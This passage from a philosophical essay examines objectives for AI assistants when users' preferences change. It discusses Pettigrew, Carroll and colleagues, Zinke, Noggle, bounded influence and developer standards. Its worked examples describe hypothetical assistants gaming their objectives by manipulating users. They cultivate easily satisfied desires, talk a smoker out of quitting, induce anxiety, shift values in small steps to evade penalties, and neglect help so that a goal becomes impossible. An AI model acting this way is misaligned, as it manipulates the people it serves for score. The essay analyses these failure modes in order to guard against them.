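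In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) criticizes a later paper by Bykvist that applies the same restriction to periods within one life, leaving out what people think about other times in their lives. Suppose you love grapes now and know you will dislike them when you are old. You would enjoy some now but don't care whether your older self gets any, so it is right to leave your present opinion out of an assessment of your old age. But people sometimes do care now about what happens to them later. If a young person cares whether they will own a certain ring in old age, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when assessing how well their life is going.

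Moreno uses an example from Thomas Nagel of someone who is adventurous when young and quiet when old. In youth they value their adventures at 10 and the quiet years to come at −5. In old age they value the quiet years at 7 and the past adventures at −3. The total is 17 if we count only how each self values its own time, and 9 if we count all four values.

This distinction seems right. On the day Mara gets her assistant, she cares a great deal about how she will spend the next twenty years, so her opinion belongs in the calculation. But including it doesn't guarantee that it will decide the outcome. She may object for a few months and then be content for decades, so the designers also have to decide how much weight to give her views at each stage.

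### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes a weighted average. For each option, we ask how highly your past, present and future selves would value the resulting world, give each self a weight so that the weights sum to one, and add up the weighted values. The simplest choice is to weight every self equally, but he rejects this mainly because of what he calls the Stoic objection.

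It arises in the case of Aneri, who is choosing between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values, and the police would give her too little scope for self-direction. But research on police recruits suggests that the training itself leads people to value conformity more. With equal weights and some figures that Pettigrew uses, the options come out like this:

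| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 | 7.33 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

So Aneri should join the police because it will make her love being in the police, even though neither her past nor her present self would choose it. The Stoics taught people to fit their desires to a world they couldn't change, but equal weights can favour changing your values even when you could have changed the world. If we use the same numbers for someone living under an oppressive regime, fighting it successfully scores 6 on average, and learning to love it scores 7.33. Pettigrew calls some of these conclusions monstrous. He could give no weight to selves with impermissible values, but liking police work is permissible, and we might still feel that Aneri had sold out.

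The result depends on how much weight her future self gets. If that weight is *w*, the past and present selves share the rest, and she should join the police whenever

2 × (1 − w) + 18 × w > 6

which means that *w* is more than (6 − 2) ÷ (18 − 2), or one quarter.

Counting only one future self is also a simplification. If Aneri has forty years of police work ahead of her and we count a self for each year, those forty selves together must have less than a quarter of the total weight for her to turn the job down. That is at most about 0.6% each if they share it equally, while her past and present selves have more than three quarters between them.

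Pettigrew proposes giving less weight to selves whose values are further from your present ones, counting only the values that bear on the decision. He argues partly from Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. The young man signs a document that gives them to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks. Parfit thought she should keep her promise, and that the older man can't release her from it because, in the sense that matters, he is no longer the person she made it to.

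Pettigrew illustrates an attractive feature of this approach with the example of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to sign, but knows that he will want the money back when he retires. If his older self got less weight only for being far off in time, a strong enough desire for the money would always outweigh his present wish to sign. If the weight also depends on how far his older self's values are from his present ones, it shrinks as the desire for the money grows. Pettigrew says that the smaller weight offsets the stronger desire, so Fernando still signs.

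Whether they do balance depends on how quickly the weight falls. In Aneri's case, if police training would raise her future self's rating to *k*, she turns the job down only if

w ≤ 4 ÷ (k − 2)

| Future self's rating of police work | Largest weight at which she turns it down |
|---|---|
| 18 | 25% |
| 42 | 10% |
| 82 | 5% |
| 402 | 1% |

If we measure the distance between her present and future values as *k* − 2, the largest safe weight halves every time the distance doubles. A weight that falls more slowly will eventually be too large. For example, one divided by the square root of the distance gives 25% at a distance of 16, which is just low enough, but 10% at a distance of 100, where the largest safe weight is 4%.

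Faster-falling weights can also fail, but at middling distances, where the failure is less obvious. Suppose the weight starts at a third and shrinks by 2% for each point of distance. It stays within the safe limit at a distance of 16 (24%, with a limit of 25%) and at 200 (0.6%, with a limit of 2%), but exceeds it at 50 (12%, with a limit of 8%). An assistant choosing how far to change someone would pick the middling change, so a designer has to check the whole range of distances, not just the extremes.

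#### Many small steps

A patient assistant may be able to avoid the penalty altogether. Suppose the future self's weight is 1 ÷ (3 + 0.75 × distance). This formula is strict enough to keep Aneri out of the police, however much she would come to love the job. At a distance of 16, the weight is under 7%.

Now suppose that she can get from conservation to the police in sixteen moves, each to a slightly more regimented job. Each move feels like a loss of 0.25 at first. Then she adapts, and her rating of the new job rises by 1, which leaves her 0.75 better off. The loss is a quarter of the rise, as it was for the direct move (4 against 16), so the weight needed to justify each move is still 25%. But each move covers a distance of only 1, at which the rule gives her future self a weight of nearly 27%. She takes the first job, and once her values have adjusted she applies the same rule again and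 takes the next. After sixteen moves she is in the police and rates her life at 6 + 16 × 0.75 = 18, having made in small steps the change that the rule forbade her to make all at once.

This works because she measures distance from her current values each time. Carroll and colleagues raise the related worry that, under Pettigrew's theory, reassessing the weights at every decision could produce inconsistent plans even if the weights are reasonable. This may not matter much for a person who makes a few big decisions in a lifetime, but an assistant that talks to its user every day has thousands of chances to shift the user's values slightly.

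The designers could measure distance from the values Mara had on the day she got the assistant. The penalty would then grow as the small steps added up. But those values would also remain the standard for the rest of her life, which is a milder form of the lock-in that comes from counting only initial wants.

Distance is also a poor guide to whether a change is for the worse. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses Fernando's case. Fernanda now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that in retirement she will want to give it to charity. If she weighted her selves by distance, she would commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give the older Fernanda more weight because her values are better. The theory can allow this because it requires only that the weights add up to one, but this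 also limits its practical guidance. A designer who hoped to avoid judging people's values would get little help from it in choosing the weights.

### Requiring every possible self to agree

A different approach does without weights and gives each self a veto. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every state of mind the user could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

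EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing, θ) for every reachable θ

Here EU(π, θ) is the expected total reward of policy π, with every step judged from the same state of mind θ. The full rule, ParetoUD, adds that the assistant shouldn't choose a policy if another permitted policy is better according to some states of mind and worse according to none.

This rule has an advantage over rules that use sums or averages. Each self only has to compare the policy with doing nothing, so nobody needs to know whether one self's 18 means the same as another's 6. An assistant also can't make a policy acceptable just by raising the user's scores. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person in an ordinary state of mind gives 5 points each time the assistant does nothing and 0 each time it influences them. Once influenced, they give 25 and 20 instead. Both selves would rather be left alone. Yet over ten steps,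 leaving them alone scores 50 under the real-time objective, while influencing them until the last step scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The unanimity rule forbids this influence because both selves rate it below doing nothing.

When every version of a person asks the assistant to leave them alone, it should do so. Bykvist might say that the influenced person is still better off, as in his example of the two lives. That could be true if the numbers measured how much the person favours each life, but the assistant has only the numbers its training produced.

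When the selves do agree on something, the rule allows the assistant to act. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which, so if the assistant's designers break ties by counting satisfied wants, it will encourage whichever career would give Taylor wants that are easier to satisfy.

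The rule blocks most changes. It lets the original Bob veto his conversion to conspiracy theories, which is what we want. But it also lets Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired, veto a nudge to exercise from her AI personal trainer, even though the energetic Diana it would produce would be glad of it. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five main worked examples, the assistant may do nothing, if we again treat showing the news as doing nothing.

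The vetoes also become harder to satisfy as the assistant becomes more persuasive, because the rule gives one to every state of mind the user could reach under any policy, including policies the assistant will never follow. Suppose the assistant could turn Mara into someone who thinks writing fiction is a shameful waste of time. That Mara would rate helping with the novel below doing nothing, so the assistant is not allowed to help the actual Mara with it, even though it has no intention of changing her in this way. If each possible self had an independent 1% chance of objecting to some piece of help, the chance that none would object is 37% with a hundred possible selves and less than 1% with five hundred.

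In the remaining example, the rule allows something it probably shouldn't. The assistant can get Charlie to drink the two units of water a day he wants by making him anxious about dehydration. The original Charlie would rather drink two units than one, and so would the anxious Charlie, who will be anxious in either case. Neither objects, and Carroll and colleagues list making him anxious as the best policy under the rule. Yet, as we saw, the anxious Charlie is much less satisfied than the original one. The rule misses this because it considers only which outcome each self prefers, not how bad it is to be that self.

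Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. They suggest that if a system cannot take any unambiguously good actions, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. This is good advice for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but not for an assistant that could help someone write a book.

A designer could instead consult only the selves that will actually exist. Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew has proposed a similar test for nudges, in which people must agree both before and after the nudge that it was beneficial. The shamed Mara would then have a veto only if the assistant actually created her. But an assistant that can change what Mara wants can often make her approve afterwards, so her agreement beforehand provides most of the protection. Even that agreement protects her little if the assistant has spent the previous month getting her not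 to mind. The designer would need to ask her before the assistant could influence her answer, and the question would have to describe a change specific enough for her to refuse.

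## Allowing for changes of desire that help the user

An assistant that did nothing would never give Mara a want she objected to, but people often need help changing what they want. Carroll and colleagues point out that this help may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots. So a second test for any rule is whether it also forbids changes that people would welcome.

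### Four welcome changes

The first two of these cases come from Zinke, and the figures are invented.

- Ann, the teenager with the terrible voice, longs to be a pop star with an intensity of 8 for ten years. With encouragement she could come to love painting instead, with an intensity of 6.
- Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants the mountains and he wants the sea, each with an intensity of 5 for a year. They can afford only one trip and won't go separately, so it would help if one of them came round.
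- Omar smokes. He craves cigarettes with an intensity of 8 and wants to stop with an intensity of 5. He asks his assistant for help.
- Priya, a music student, could learn to love Bartók's string quartets. She would spend a year wishing she were listening to something else, with an intensity of 2, and then love them with an intensity of 6 for nine years.

Here is what an assistant would gain over ten years by bringing about each change. (The couple share an assistant, which counts both their wants.)

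| Rule | Ann | The couple | Omar | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing objective | 140 | 10 | 20 | 52 |
| No credit for satisfied wants | 80 | 5 | 50 | −2 |
| Original wants at baseline weights, plus frustrated induced wants | 0 | 0 | −60 | −2 |
| Ban on influence | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| User must agree beforehand | She refuses | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if she asks |

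The debit rule in the second row relieves frustration well, but it gives the assistant no reason to teach anyone to love anything. The ban forbids all four changes unless they would have happened anyway. Asking beforehand works well except with Ann, who doesn't want to hear about painting.

Omar's case is the most alarming. If he keeps smoking, his score under the summing objective is 80 − 50 = 30. If he quits and the craving fades, his score is 50, so the assistant gains 20 by helping him. But it can raise his score to 80, a gain of 50, by persuading him that he doesn't really want to stop, much as Alice's assistant did with her diet.

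Counting only original wants makes this worse. Omar had his craving before he had an assistant, so it still counts in full even after he has lost it. If he quits, he scores 50 for his wish to stop and −80 for a craving he no longer feels, so the assistant loses 60 points by helping him quit as he asked.

Giving every possible self a veto doesn't work either, because one of Omar's possible selves is desperate for a cigarette and could veto the change. Requiring only approval after the fact would probably allow all four changes, but it would also allow Mara's fifty puzzles.

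Bob rates the first conspiracy theory −100 and each later one +100, but a student could give string quartets the same ratings. Carroll and colleagues observe that a new story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable, so the formal structure alone may not settle which objective is right. The designers have to give the assistant information about a change beyond the ratings, and philosophers and computer scientists have suggested several kinds.

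### How the want arose

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone forms it in response to what they can and can't have. A designer could refuse credit for all such preferences, but this would rule out Ann's painting and many people's careers.

Zinke mentions two finer tests for changes of desire. One, which draws on Jon Elster and Luc Bovens, separates deliberate from unconscious adaptation. The other, which draws on Donald Bruckner, is whether the person endorses the change on reflection.

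Deliberate changes of desire include Omar's decision to quit, but not a change in which puzzles gradually become part of Mara's mornings without her noticing. But Zinke hopes that Ann will forget about being a pop star once she is interested in something else, which would hardly be deliberate. (Zinke also suggests introducing her to punk, where her voice might matter less.) An assistant could get past this filter by openly arguing for the puzzles until Mara deliberately gave up her novel.

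Bruckner's filter would allow Ann's change if she was glad of it after thinking it over. But it might allow Mara's for the same reason. The filter is stricter if Mara must also consider how she came to like puzzles, since she might be less pleased to learn that the assistant chose them because they were an easy desire to satisfy. Even then, she might not mind, as plenty of people keep enjoying something after learning that an advertisement gave them the taste for it.

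*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* instead argues that people sometimes make a mistake in reasoning, by changing the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. Suppose Ann wanted to sing because she wanted an audience, and she now counts her cat as an audience. Checking for this mistake would catch some self-deception, but Mara can come to like puzzles without making it.

*Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (Noggle, 1995) examines desires acquired through conditioning, meaning repeated reward or punishment. In one example, a psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him to want to bark like a dog at anyone wearing a necktie. Jill has the same desire, but she lives in a culture where mourners wear neckties and people customarily greet them by barking. Most people would say that barking is part of Jill's good but not of Jack's, even if a drug removed any distress they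 felt at holding back. Noggle calls Jack's desire alien and Jill's authentic.

Consent doesn't fully explain the difference. Hansel chooses to condition himself to work harder, and his new desire to work seems to be his own. But when another psychologist conditions Gretel to want more conditioning, her consent to the next session is worth very little. If an assistant gets Mara not to mind being changed before it asks her permission, her consent is worth very little for the same reason.

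Noggle's explanation is that conditioning can create "quasi-beliefs". These combine with existing desires to produce new ones, as beliefs do, but the person can't find them by introspection or correct them with evidence. Noggle once cut himself with a knife while opening a box. The following week, he felt a sudden urge not to touch the knife, although he still believed it was safe to use. A desire is alien if the quasi-belief behind it contradicts what the person believes.

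So whether Hansel's desire to work is authentic depends on how he trains himself. If he is starving and a colleague feeds him a biscuit whenever he works hard, he acquires the quasi-belief that hard work relieves hunger. Once the biscuits stop, he knows this is false, so his desire to work is alien even though he chose the training. If he is well fed and the biscuit makes him feel proud, he acquires the quasi-belief that hard work raises his self-esteem. He agrees with that, so the desire is authentic.

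This account is persuasive for Jack but gives awkward results for an assistant. A daily puzzle would teach Mara that puzzles are fun, which she also believes, so her new want would be authentic. Noggle accepts that conditioning someone against their will can produce an authentic desire, though it probably still wrongs them. Omar might choose a therapy that pairs cigarettes with nausea. If it left him with a quasi-belief that the next cigarette would make him sick at once, and he knew it wouldn't, his aversion would be alien, even though he would probably be delighted with it.

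### What the user would want if informed and reflective

Another approach is to ignore how the want arose and ask what the user would want after learning the facts and thinking carefully. Carroll and colleagues call an objective of this kind a privileged reward, because one state of mind, θ*, judges every step:

Privileged score = Σ R(θ\*, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Their examples include correcting for people's cognitive biases and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. They see nothing wrong with the objective if the designers choose θ* well. But choosing θ* means deciding which version of the user is right, a moral judgement the designers have to make themselves, however much data they have about the user.

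A fixed θ* removes the direct reward for changing Mara's wants, since her new wants don't affect the score. It also suits Omar, whose informed self presumably wants to stop. But the assistant can still move people away from θ*. If Derek's θ* includes wanting to be a poet, the assistant will make him one even if he hates it.

Information doesn't always settle what to want, either. Zinke argues that the honeymoon and pop-star cases still arise even if we count only the preferences people would have after calm, fully informed deliberation. Ann and Ben could know everything about both resorts and still disagree. The teenage Ann could accept that she will never sing well and still long to.

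Priya's case is harder still, because she can't find out what it is like to love the quartets without acquiring the taste. If we therefore give the informed Priya the taste, it seems we must also give the informed Mara a love of puzzles, so that she knows what she would be missing.

Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) discusses avoiding the choice between selves by looking for a deeper preference that stays the same. Someone may prefer a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty and the train at ninety, but at both ages simply want whatever gives them the most physical pleasure. Similarly, Priya may always have wanted music that rewards close attention, in which case teaching her to hear the quartets satisfies a want she already had. Pettigrew doubts that every change has such a preference underneath it, and gives adopting a child as an example where one is hard to find.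 A designer also faces the opposite danger, that the assistant could use a deep enough want, such as wanting to enjoy her mornings, to claim that Mara had wanted puzzles all along.

Pettigrew also separates lasting changes from temptation. Suppose you plan to spend five minutes on social media, want thirty once you have logged on, and later wish you had stopped at five. People usually side with the self who planned on five minutes, because the desire for thirty disappears as soon as you log off. They are much less inclined to side with the earlier self when the change lasts, as it does for a new parent.

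This helps Omar, who could ask the assistant to stop ordering cigarettes and to ignore him when he begs, just as someone might install an app that logs them off after five minutes. But it doesn't distinguish Priya from Mara, because the new tastes of both last. And if a designer discounted only short-lived desires, the assistant would gain by making temptations last long enough to count.

A more modest rule doesn't require working out what an ideal Mara would want. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that an assistant should not, on average, make the factual beliefs that shape people's preferences less accurate. This would stop it from soothing Alice with false reassurance about her diet, but would allow a frank conversation with Ann about her voice. The rule is worth having, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from cultivating easily satisfied desires without deception, such as an interest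 in crosswords.

### How worthwhile the wanted thing is

Perhaps the obvious difference between the quartets and the puzzles is that the quartets are better. *The Desire Machine* offers a theory that can say so. On this theory desires, like beliefs and fears, can fit their objects well or badly. It is fitting to fear something that could harm you, to believe something true, and to desire something desirable. Satisfying a want benefits you more the more fitting the want is. In the notation used here, each want gets an extra weight, *F*:

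Score = Σ Fᵢ × Iᵢ × Dᵢ × Sᵢ

Suppose *F* is 1 for Mara's novel. The assistant then chooses the novel over the fifty small wants if each small want has a weight below 0.15, as with the discount for induced wants. Wanting the number of fish in the Amazon to be even would presumably get a weight close to zero, which is why the theory can imply that life after the desire machine is worse.

With sensible weights, the rule handles all four cases well. Omar's health counts for more than his craving, and Priya's new taste counts for more than a catchier one would. Painting is worth doing, and so is a holiday in either place.

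However, some worthwhile things are easy to supply. Mara might come to want birdsong outside her window, which she already has, or to live in a town with a fine old library, which she already does. These are good things to want, and if fifty such desires have weights near 1, they can outweigh the novel just as the puzzles did. Although weighting by worth stops the assistant from cultivating trivial desires, the assistant still has a reason to cultivate ones that are easy to satisfy.

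Somebody also has to choose the weights. *The Desire Machine* admits that this gives up pure subjectivism, the view that only a person's own desires determine what is good for them. To stay closer to that view, it lets what is desirable vary between individuals, as dog food is desirable for a dog but not for its owner. That is plausible, but it makes the designers' job harder, because they can't publish one list of worthwhile activities and would have to decide whether string quartets are good for Priya in particular. A company that chose this objective to keep its own values out of the advice would be using those values to set the weights.

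One could try to avoid ranking the objects of desire by requiring only that a person's desires fit together. For example, you shouldn't want something you know is impossible, or want to have different desires from the ones you have. This would count against Ann's ambition. *The Desire Machine* objects that coherence is too easy to achieve. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires, and someone with no desires is perfectly coherent. An adult's desires also aren't a coherent extension of the ones they had at five, though there is usually nothing wrong with the change.

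*Constructive Alignment* includes such a rule, which limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Its example is someone who takes on more work to support their family and then never sees them. The paper's remedy is for that person to revise the goal so that it serves the family again. An assistant could also reduce the conflict by making the person care less about the family.

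*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) moves further away from wants by proposing to measure what an AI system adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish. Ruan warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Under the proposal, below certain thresholds, gains of one kind can't make up for losses of another. If being able to pursue a serious project were one of the protected capabilities, no number of puzzles could compensate Mara for losing it. But Ruan deliberately gives no equations and leaves the measurements for later, so the proposal describes what to value but can't yet serve as an objective for training an assistant.

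### How far and how fast wants may change

Designers who don't want to judge whether a change is good could limit its size. *Constructive Alignment* calls this bounded influence. At each time *t*, let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences we would expect Mara to have with the assistant and those we would expect her to have on some baseline. The rule sets two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

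The first limits the total amount of influence. The paper presents the second as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far Mara can be from the baseline at any moment. It would therefore block even a gradual change once she had moved far enough. To limit speed, the designers would have to cap how much Δ can rise from one step to the next.

A lasting change also uses far more of the budget than a brief one, because the budget adds up the distance at every step. If Priya's love of the quartets puts her 2 units from the baseline for nine years, or 108 months, it uses 216 units. A two-month craze of the same size uses 4. With a budget of 100, the assistant could take her through twenty-five crazes but couldn't give her one lasting taste. Omar could stop smoking for about four years before the assistant had to let him start again.

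That example assumes that the baseline is no assistant at all. *Constructive Alignment* allows other baselines and suggests that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education. If a good music teacher would have got Priya to love the quartets, the assistant can do the same without using any of its budget. Omar's baseline could be a good clinic and Ann's a sensible parent. Such baselines are an improvement, and the paper concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction. But a designer who chooses a *good* teacher as the baseline is again judging which changes are good.

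Within the limits, the assistant's incentives stay the same. If it still has the summing objective, it will use its whole allowance on cultivating whichever desires are easiest to satisfy, which may leave none for a taste for Bartók. A limit is most useful as protection against mistakes in some other rule, because it keeps the damage small while the designers find out what has gone wrong.

### Trying existing wants first

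Zinke offers a rule that needs neither a budget nor a ranking of activities. The Preference Principle says to satisfy people's actual preferences first, and to change them only if satisfying them is impossible, because they are highly unrealistic or contradict each other. (Zinke means preferences for things in themselves that would survive informed reflection.)

This principle gives the right answer for Ann at both ages. It also protects Mara, because the assistant can help her write the novel and so mustn't talk her out of it. The answer for Omar depends on whether his craving would survive reflection. If it would, he has two conflicting preferences, and the principle doesn't determine which one to change. It gives no reason to teach Priya anything, since she has no impossible wants for the quartets to replace.

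A designer would also have to define "impossible". Helping with the novel takes 80 units of effort. An assistant with only 79 can't do it, and might conclude that it should remove Mara's desire to write the book, even though she could finish it with a friend's help. Worse, if the assistant scores higher by changing her desires than by satisfying them, it has a reason to let the novel become impossible, which it could do by neglecting to help.

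Zinke's deeper worry, as with the preference adjustment machine, is that someone who values only preference satisfaction can't justify such a principle. The idea that satisfied preferences are good is immediately appealing, but giving priority to the preferences people already have needs a separate defence, such as an appeal to autonomy.

A defender of preference satisfaction can reply, with Barry, that the goal is for people to get what they actually want. The theory itself then gives priority to existing wants. If frustration is bad, the second half of the principle follows, because losing a hopeless ambition at least ends the frustration.

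This reply justifies a preference for helping, but not the strict priority that the principle requires. Helping Mara with the novel gains twice as many points as removing the ambition, but it takes sixteen times the effort, and the assistant could use the effort saved on her other wants. A defender who insists that it help her anyway has to say that saving effort doesn't justify changing what she wants, which sounds very much like respect for her autonomy.

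The defender could instead treat the principle as a rule of thumb, arguing that attempts to change what other people want usually go badly. This is sound advice for parents, but the argument becomes less convincing as assistants get better at changing people, which is when Mara most needs the protection.

Zinke's argument is a serious problem for preference utilitarians, but designers are free to decide that it matters whether Mara shapes her own desires. If they do, they can't describe the assistant as only maximising the satisfaction of her preferences.

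### Standards that developers publish

Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people generally help each other acceptably without a theory of how to weigh a person's earlier and later selves. Some developers rely on this kind of ordinary judgement when describing how their assistants should behave.

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values it wants its assistant, Claude, to have and which it uses in training. The document lists several things for Claude to balance, including a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, autonomy and long-term wellbeing, but gives no formula for adding them up.

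The document tells Claude not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can just supply it unless they have said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

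Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such friends because the friends add something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. This resembles the distinction between wanting and liking in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and it would count against an assistant that cultivated a craving for its own company.

The constitution also asks Claude not to be paternalistic or impose its own idea of what is good for people. It points Claude instead to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being good for someone, in which flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation are generally seen as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and supporting a person's growth as a sign of real care.

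This standard combines several of the filters. It depends on what the user would endorse, how the assistant influences them, and some judgements about what is worthwhile. It would let Claude help Omar quit and teach Priya about Bartók, and it favours being honest with Ann over distracting her. However, nobody can calculate in advance what it permits. "On reflection" is no more precise here than in Bruckner's filter, and Mara might endorse her puzzles after a year of them. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document.

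OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced an earlier version, emphasised customisation and intellectual freedom. OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. That would rule out secretly trying to get Mara interested in puzzles. It would also seem to rule out fostering Ann's interest in painting so that she forgets about singing, unless the assistant told her what it was doing.

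OpenAI has a more specific policy on attachment to ChatGPT. According to Search Engine Journal, the company defines emotional reliance as unhealthy attachment that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life. It trains the model to detect when users treat it as their main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with real people. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, based on its own evaluations and reviews by clinicians.

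This policy targets the desire an assistant can most easily satisfy, which is the desire for more of the assistant. Developers can look for signs of it in conversations without first deciding what makes a desire authentic or worthwhile. Looking for such signs would be much harder with Mara's puzzles, because an unhealthy interest in crosswords looks almost exactly like a healthy one.
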